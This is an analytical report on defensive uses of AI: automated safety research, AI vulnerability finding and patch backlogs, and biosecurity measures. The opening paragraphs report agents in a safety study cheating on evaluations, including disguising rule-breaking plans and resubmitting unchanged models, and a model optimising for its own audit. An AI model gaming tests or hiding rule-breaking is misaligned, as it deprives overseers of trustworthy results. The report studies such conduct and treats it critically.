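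In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. This is the study's closest example of one generation of AI making the next one safer. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, which probably inflated its result.

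An AI monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. The study's reported results included none of the flagged methods. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

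The study's main limitation is that it covers only failures for which good tests already exist. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests only approximate behavior in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some dangerous behavior appears only after an AI has worked independently for days, and observing it requires long, expensive runs.

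Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Someone has to judge what the test results imply about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

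Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all share the same flaw. Agents with the same training are more likely to share flaws than a varied group of people, so many automated studies may together provide much less assurance than their number suggests.

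Automated safety research is a good use of computing power for problems with reliable tests. For other problems, better tests and human judgement are scarcer than agent-hours, so more computing power would help less.

### Do defensive tools also help attackers?

A tool that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI for defence may also speed up offence and shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. It cites a study suggesting that biology already favours the attacker and that AI may make this worse. Safety research has a similar problem. Anthropic has published the software its agents used, and anyone who replaced the safety tests with capability tests could search for more powerful models in much the same way. Frontier companies already run such searches, so the publication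 probably helps them little, but it could help developers who are further behind.

One reply is that faster progress can favor defenders even when it produces more weapons than shields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this argument with a simple model. Large organisations defend with the latest science, while small, dangerous groups attack with science that is T years old. If science grows at rate g a year, and s and o are the shares of it that help defence and offence, then:

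$$\frac{\text{defensive capabilities}}{\text{offensive capabilities}} = \frac{s}{o}(1+g)^{T}$$

A higher g raises this ratio whatever the values of s and o, because the same delay puts attackers further behind when science moves quickly. If s and o are equal and science doubles during the delay, defenders have twice the attackers' capabilities. If science doubles twice in that time, they have four times the attackers' capabilities.

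AI could weaken this advantage by giving small groups immediate access to some fraction x of the newest capabilities. The ratio becomes:

$$\frac{s}{o\left(\frac{1-x}{(1+g)^{T}}+x\right)}$$

If x is one half, the defenders' advantage in the example falls from 2 to 1.33, and faster science raises it only to 1.6. The advantage stays below 2 however fast science becomes. If x is 1, faster science does not change the advantage.

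The model also assumes that the delay stays the same when science speeds up. If attackers speed up as much as the frontier does, the delay shrinks in proportion and the defenders' advantage stays the same. The model doesn't distinguish between having a defensive capability and installing it, which can take years. It provides no reassurance when the danger comes from a large organisation or its own AI agents, because they have the newest science.

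The reply is therefore strongest for policies that directly keep attackers delayed, such as giving defenders early access. It is weaker for publishing a powerful general tool and hoping that defenders use it first, because this does not preserve the delay.

An advantage for defence in one field may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in a world with little regulation and broad access to advanced AI, because the technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. The paper still accepts that defensive acceleration could avoid some of the risks, which justifies funding it but not dropping other protections.

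### Who decides what counts as defensive?

Whether surveillance counts as a defensive technology can depend on whom you ask. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that surveillance technologies might prevent harm where many people have powerful AI, and asks how to design them to limit abuse. Buterin would object to a system that gave a central authority that much power, even if it stopped attacks. He considers a technology defensive if it is naturally better at protecting than destroying and keeps people safe without assuming that the people in charge are good.

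IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a large shift of resources toward defence. Its proposed guidelines would also draw on advice from frontier companies, which know the research best but would benefit from a broad definition of safety work. Buterin also distrusts governments. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules.

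Funders can avoid part of this dispute by using prizes and purchase commitments to pay for results that outsiders can check. An engineer can confirm that a software flaw is gone, and an auditor can count the respirators in a warehouse. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish that a research project made AI safer without also making it more capable. A tax break for "defensive research" would leave the most room for relabelling other work as defensive, because each company would classify its own work first and the government would have to prove it wrong.

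## Defensive AI in cybersecurity

Software security is the best test of defensive AI so far, because engineers can check whether a flaw is gone. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Early access to powerful models has therefore most helped organisations that control their own code and can fix it quickly.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank website look genuine. A flaw like this stops being dangerous only after five steps:

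1. **Finding:** someone, or an AI model, notices a suspected flaw in the code.
2. **Confirming:** a security expert reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and checks that no fix already exists.
3. **Writing a patch:** a programmer or a model changes the code to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. **Acceptance:** the maintainers, who are responsible for the software, approve the patch and release a new version.
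5. **Installation:** everyone who runs the software updates it.

wolfSSL's maintainers had released a fix by the time of the update. The last step depends on the makers and owners of all those devices.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts how many of its models' findings in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) have reached each stage. These are the totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

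| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | not counted |

Outside firms have reviewed about one in six of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

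### The steps AI has sped up

Finding software flaws is the part of cyber defense that has changed the most. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. A codebase that one model has searched may therefore still contain many flaws that a newer model can find.

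AI can also write patches quickly. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152.

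The contest covered only the first three steps. DARPA used tests to decide whether a patch worked, and no maintainer had to take responsibility for it. In real open-source projects, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so most of the delay probably comes from something other than writing the code.

Models are also getting better at cyberattacks. UK AISI measures this by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this task length doubled roughly every eight months. Its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that newer models were ahead of that trend. IFP now puts the doubling time at about five months.

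People who find a software flaw usually give its maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing it. With a five-month doubling time, the tasks that models can complete become about 1.5 times as long in those 90 days, and about three times as long in eight months, which is IFP's estimate of how far followers trail the frontier. The trend describes performance on tests, and a task that is twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful. Still, the trend means defenders can't treat the arrival of Mythos as a single emergency with an end date.

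### Confirmation and acceptance still depend on people

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, who have to understand a flaw and make sure the patch doesn't break other people's software.

Companies can patch flaws much faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own software and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number patched in Anthropic's whole open-source programme, even though Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos. The comparison is rough because the flaws may have been easier, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies' control over their own code.

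Anthropic responded to the review backlog with OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October that sends findings to maintainers who opt in, without a human checking them first. In a trial described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional security testers assessed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, said AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but Anthropic's were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

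The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that they decided 19 of the 34 published reports from the scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

These results are compatible, because a bug can be real without being a security problem for the project. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% includes bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because ordinary users can't reach that part of the code. Claude also overrates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while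 the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Overstated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

OSS Scanner therefore moves the work of confirming flaws to people who already have too little time to approve patches. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic intends it for teams that can keep up with verified reports and still have capacity to spare, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

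### How many flaws have been fixed?

VulnCheck, which sells data about software vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings on a date when the dashboard showed 629 patches. VulnCheck's Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421.

In the roughly two months to 2 November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. The number of flaws Claude suspected rose by 11,813 over the same period, so even by the dashboard's count there were more than 50 new suspected flaws for every new fix.

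Delays also waste some of the work. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting, though Claude may have found some of the same flaws twice.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger has been exaggerated. It tracked 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that came from Anthropic's work, and attackers had exploited only two of them. This is weak evidence because maintainers often fix a flaw before its entry appears, so the low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were not useful to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time.

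### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, arguing that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it expanded the project to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

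Anthropic chose the initial restriction, but the US government later imposed its own. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* links to the company's statement on an export control directive that suspended all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By August, Anthropic was again offering the abilities of Mythos 5 to defenders, through a scanning service that did not let customers use the model directly. TNW (2026) reported that a person had to approve every patch.

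In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

- **Defense Access** allows security teams to investigate incidents, analyse malicious software and confirm flaws. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may also qualify.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that an organisation has permission to test.
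- **Specialized Access** is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. It has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic tested these access levels on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

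The test shows that Anthropic can give different users very different abilities with the same model, but not how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work or whether a determined attacker could pass the identity checks. The joint review for the top level gives the US government influence over which foreign infrastructure operators can use the least restricted version.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said in September that it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. Anthropic's programme has more detailed figures on what defenders have achieved.

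### What the head start achieved

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that only 33 organisations supplied the partner data. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

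The organisations had released more than 9,300 patches, or about seven for every 100 flaws found. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher. Even so, defenders spent much of their head start finding flaws they had not yet fixed. If models like Mythos become widely available around the end of 2026, as IFP expects, attackers will be able to use them to look for the remaining flaws.

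These totals don't include some of the benefits. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual in one release. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

The value of the head start also depends on how much better Mythos was than models that attackers could already use. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that it was better at finding flaws, which would mean that the restriction kept little from attackers. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks. It says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that Mythos stands out in finding the most sophisticated ones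 and in exploiting flaws. If so, restricting access to Mythos made attacks harder even if it did little to hide the flaws.

### Operation Patchlight

IFP wants the US government to build on Glasswing and Daybreak with Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source code. The operation would give AI security tools and free computing power to the defenders of critical infrastructure, and coordinate the work of AI companies, maintainers and industry. IFP suggests the operation could later cover private code used in critical infrastructure.

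Glasswing's results support the aim of this proposal but suggest spending the money differently. Anthropic already has more than 31,000 suspected flaws awaiting outside review, so paying for more scanning would mostly lengthen the queue. The programme would achieve more if it paid people to confirm flaws and maintainers to review patches, and if it measured success by the number of fixes installed.

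Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund in Claude credits for open-source security, compared with $4 million in direct donations under Glasswing. Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but they can't replace the income a volunteer would lose by taking time off work.

Another way to reduce the backlog is to remove whole groups of risks at once. In a study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that OpenSSH, a remote-access program, let unknown users reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. A fix in the next version put about 20% of the program's code out of their reach. This kind of change protects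 against flaws that nobody has found yet, so maintainers don't have to deal with each one separately.

### The Great Refactor

IFP also supports the Great Refactor, a proposal to use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. Much of this code is in older languages such as C, in which a mistake can let a program read or change parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Rust is "memory-safe", meaning it rejects most code with this kind of mistake before the program can run.

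The possible benefit is large because about two-thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic lists on its dashboard are memory errors. Memory errors probably make up a smaller share of all software flaws, since the sample depends on which programs Anthropic scanned and what its models are good at finding.

Translating code into Rust would not fix every flaw. The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in how the library checked certificates, and a faithful translation would have reproduced it. The dashboard also lists a memory error in a Rust file from Suricata, a network monitoring program. Rust programmers can bypass the language's protections in sections marked "unsafe", and new Rust code often has to work alongside old C code.

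One project suggests the translation itself is feasible. In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used AI to port it to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day. Ten projects working at that speed could translate 300 million lines in about 20 months, well before IFP's deadline.

But Bun is an unusually favourable case. It was written in Zig, a much newer language than C, so the port is weak evidence about decades-old C code that few people still understand. Because Anthropic owns Bun, the people who wanted the new version could also decide to adopt it. The Great Refactor would have to persuade many independent teams to take responsibility for code they did not write, in a language some of them don't use.

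The number of lines translated also doesn't show whether the new program behaves the same way in every situation that matters, how much of it bypasses Rust's protections, or how many new mistakes it contains. A funder could test the proposal properly by translating several old C libraries, having outside experts look for flaws in both versions, and recording how many users switch.

### Shared threat hunting

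IFP's other proposals would help even when a patch arrives late. One is a shared system for hunting attackers across the internet. A bank might see one strange login and a cloud company might see an unusual data transfer, without either company knowing that the two events belong to the same campaign. IFP wants internet, cloud, financial and security companies to combine such signals to track AI-driven attacks across thousands of targets. They could use federated analytics, in which each company analyses its own data and shares only the results.

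This system does not exist yet, and IFP suggests that companies build it with the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. US guidance from 2014 already gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. Privacy concerns would be harder to resolve, because a system that can follow attackers across many networks could also follow ordinary users.

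IFP also wants AI to search continuously for signs of a break-in. Companies usually pay for such detailed investigations only after they discover an attack. Continuous searches would limit the damage from flaws that defenders haven't found or fixed. They would also produce false alarms, which could create another queue for human experts.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI may favor defenders over attackers, partly because defenders have access to the code. A company can use AI to search its software for vulnerabilities before release, when customers don't yet depend on it and fixes are easy. It can also give its security team more information than an outside attacker would have, and a fix in a shared library can protect every product that uses it. Restricted access also gives defenders better models than attackers have for a few months. Anthropic expects that important code will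 eventually be much more secure.

Attackers benefit when organisations are slow to install patches. They need only one working route into a system, and they can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after it was patched. If AI makes that comparison faster, organisations have less time to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

If maintainers take two weeks to fix a flaw and a company installs updates every three months, the company could remain exposed for up to about three and a half months after the flaw is reported. Halving the time to write and approve the patch would shorten that by one week, while installing updates twice as often would shorten it by about six weeks.

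*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. Some have neglected security because attackers had little to gain from targeting them. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will lower the cost of each additional attack, making smaller and poorer targets worth attacking. They also expect attackers to exploit new flaws sooner. These organisations would then have to patch faster than today's best defenders do.

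By their argument, AI could make the best software safer while leaving many of its users worse off. Mozilla can repair hundreds of flaws in one release, but a small hospital running an old system may gain nothing from this. The long-run advantage that Anthropic predicts also depends on stronger models eventually running out of serious flaws to find. The jump from 22 to 271 flaws found in Firefox suggests that they had not run out by the spring of 2026.

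Governments that want to help organisations that patch late should therefore prioritise defences that require little work from those organisations. IFP proposes strengthening security at the cloud companies and outside IT providers that attackers use to reach thousands of customers at once. Software makers can make updates easier to install, and organisations can require a second proof of identity at login, use safer default settings and keep detailed records of network activity. Anthropic recommends these basic measures because they improve security even when a patch does not arrive in time.

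## Defences against biological threats

In biology, AI may help attackers sooner than defenders, even when both have the same models, because a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people one at a time. Software is easier to defend in this respect, since a company can send a patch to every customer at almost no cost.

### Why attackers may benefit first

IFP argues that AI speeds up attackers more than defenders because it mostly supplies knowledge. Attackers mainly lack information and tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually learned by doing the work, while defenders mainly lack factories and other physical capacity.

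Amdahl's law shows how large the difference could be. Suppose, as an illustration, that acquiring knowledge takes up 80% of an attacker's time and 20% of a defender's. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the attacker finishes in 28% of the original time and the defender in 82%. The attacker gains more whenever acquiring knowledge takes up a larger share of the attacker's time than of the defender's.

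*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 paper by Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, argues that biology favours attackers even without AI. It describes five asymmetries, which Stephen Turner summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Pathogens spread by themselves, while vaccines must be developed, approved and distributed. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions and must be funded continuously. An attacker can pick any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, and choose the time and place. An attacker who fails can try again, whereas a single defensive failure could be catastrophic.

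The fifth asymmetry is that defenders can work openly and have more money, better equipment and easier access to science than attackers. Of the defenders' advantages, AI is most likely to erode this one.

These asymmetries apply once someone attacks, but very few people try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Most people with the skill to carry out an attack have no wish to do so. But far more people lack this training, and AI could add to the danger by giving the skill to the few of them who want to cause harm.

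### The novice trial

The best evidence on whether AI can help novices produce a virus comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a laboratory virus not known to cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials they needed.

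Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

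The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results cover separate skills and do not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

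### What newer models change

The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations, suggests that the age of the models mattered more than it had seemed. It reports that the models often gave wrong advice, including on which materials to use, and that 2026 models are more accurate. Some of the public's protection in 2025 therefore came from model errors, which developers are steadily removing. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience in the laboratory is also a weak barrier. Both articles come from the biosecurity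 organisation SecureBio.

Better advice may still not be enough. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Tests of the models alone point to growing ability. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Well-resourced attackers differ from the participants in the trial, because a team with money and trained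 staff can recognise bad advice and make better use of good advice.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares its Beam model with Kimi K3 in a planning exercise with novices and concludes that neither gives them material help. However, the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage, and the size of the uplift for novices will remain unknown until someone publishes a laboratory trial of 2026 models. Most of the defences below take so long to build that governments would have to start before such results are available.

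### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

In August 2026, Guerra and colleagues at RAND proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures would limit access to dangerous information, make the necessary materials harder to get, detect misuse and deter people from trying. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

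RAND's plan has several layers partly because attackers differ. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can usually get both, so other governments mostly have to deter it. Guerra and colleagues count public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, because an attack achieves less if the country can contain it quickly.

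Governments can also deter attackers if they can prove who was responsible for an attack. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, but it has separately warned that AI could design agents that evade today's attribution methods. Preparedness is the safer basis for deterrence because it works even when nobody can identify the attacker.

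Restrictions on AI models and data have a large gap. EU rules on the riskiest general-purpose models require evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports, but they partly exempt openly released models, whose safeguards users can remove. Small specialised models can also be powerful. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra is most concerned about open biological tools and data from universities, and wants tiered access that still lets legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. IFP suggests pilots that cover only narrow subsets of pathogen data, which would limit the burden on research.

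### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. This screening is the only one of the four layers of defence discussed below that can stop an attack before anyone releases a pathogen.

Most of the burden would fall on suppliers and on researchers whose orders take longer. The checks run quickly, so the time needed to introduce them depends mainly on writing the rules and getting every supplier to comply. One careless supplier can undermine the others' checks, because an attacker needs only one supplier to fill the order.

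AI can help both those who screen synthesis orders and those who try to evade screening. Traditional screening looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can also help predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists orders redesigned by AI as a current gap in screening. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) proposes checking metadata and audit logs before synthesis, which would give screeners something to examine besides the sequence. Screening needs legal requirements more than it needs better AI, because no algorithm can make an unwilling company screen its orders.

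In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no binding system for verifying that synthesis companies screen properly. By late November the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. The rules' effect will depend on how many suppliers they bind and who checks compliance. IFP had also asked Congress to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation title of a larger biotechnology bill. The title would require suppliers to screen both customers and orders, and as a statute it would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than the new rules.

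### Detecting an outbreak early

Most tests for infection look for a particular pathogen, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. IFP wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on adding it to the existing surveillance of travellers, wastewater and hospital patients.

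Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks sooner means facing one-sixteenth as many cases. The CDC already collects the samples, so it could probably build a detection system faster than new factories could be built, but laboratories would still need sequencing machines and trained staff.

AI is well suited to searching the billions of data points that sampling produces and to finding unusual patterns across separate records of human, animal and plant disease. The startup Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. AI can't find a pathogen where nobody takes samples, and an alert achieves little if officials wait weeks to act on it.

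The CDC's surveillance networks already exist, but the $80 million system is a funding proposal. It needs money and a decision more than new legal powers.

### Stockpiles and standby factories

IFP wants Congress to fund the existing US Strategic National Stockpile reliably enough to hold respirators and medicines for use from the first day of a pandemic. Respirators protect against almost any airborne pathogen, while a medicine helps only if it works against the new one. Governments can build a stockpile within months if suppliers have spare capacity, but they have to keep paying to replace expired stock.

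Responding to a new pathogen requires manufacturing a new product, and a new plant usually takes years to build, far longer than a response window of four to eight months. IFP therefore also recommends "warm-base" manufacturing, which means paying factories to keep equipment and staff ready between emergencies. This annual spending has no visible benefit in a year without a pandemic, which makes it an easy target for budget cuts.

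AI helps most with finding and designing treatments. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) notes that AI-designed treatments still need laboratory validation, clinical testing and large-scale manufacturing, and recommends a network of production sites across the country. AI may help choose trial sites or catch production faults, but researchers must still wait to see how people's bodies respond. Standby factories and the advance purchase commitments IFP recommends for broad-spectrum antivirals depend on government funding. Private manufacturers have no general legal duty to keep spare capacity.

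Britain has recently put more money into the parts of biological defence that AI can speed up. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to help discover medicines and vaccines, and will work to stop people from using AI to build biological weapons.

### Cleaning indoor air

Cleaner air protects people without anyone having to identify the pathogen. IFP recommends large trials of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light meant to kill germs in occupied rooms, and of glycol vapours, which disinfect the air. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of physical protection against attacks that could be unusually severe.

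Air cleaning could weaken two of the attacker's advantages in RAND's analysis. An installed system is already running when an outbreak begins, and changing the pathogen's design does not necessarily defeat it. Air cleaning would not stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence, according to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*.

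The cost depends on how many buildings need equipment and how much each device costs to run, and IFP gives no total. Deployment will probably take several years, because researchers have to test safety and effectiveness in real buildings before owners buy and install the devices. AI could help analyse the trials or decide where to put devices, but researchers would still need evidence that fewer people fall ill.

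IFP wants the results to inform changes to ASHRAE's engineering standard for controlling infectious particles in buildings (Standard 241). It asks Congress for incentives to buy the equipment, so owners could still decline. Governments could begin with hospitals, public transport and other places where an outbreak would spread quickly or disrupt essential work.

### From detection to protection

The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days, according to *The Defender's Advantage*. The table uses these two figures and assumes that design takes 30 days today and that manufacturing and delivering enough doses for most people takes another 180 days.

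| Step after detection | COVID pace | COVID pace, instant design | 100-day goal, instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Testing and authorisation | 296 days | 296 days | 70 days |
| Manufacture and delivery | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| **Total** | **506 days** | **476 days** | **250 days** |

Designing a vaccine instantly would shorten the COVID timeline by only 6%. Testing and authorisation would then take up 62% of the remaining time. If regulators and developers also met the 100-day goal, manufacture and delivery would become the main delay, at 72% of the total. Standby factories that halved the time for manufacture and delivery would save 90 days, three times as much as instant design.

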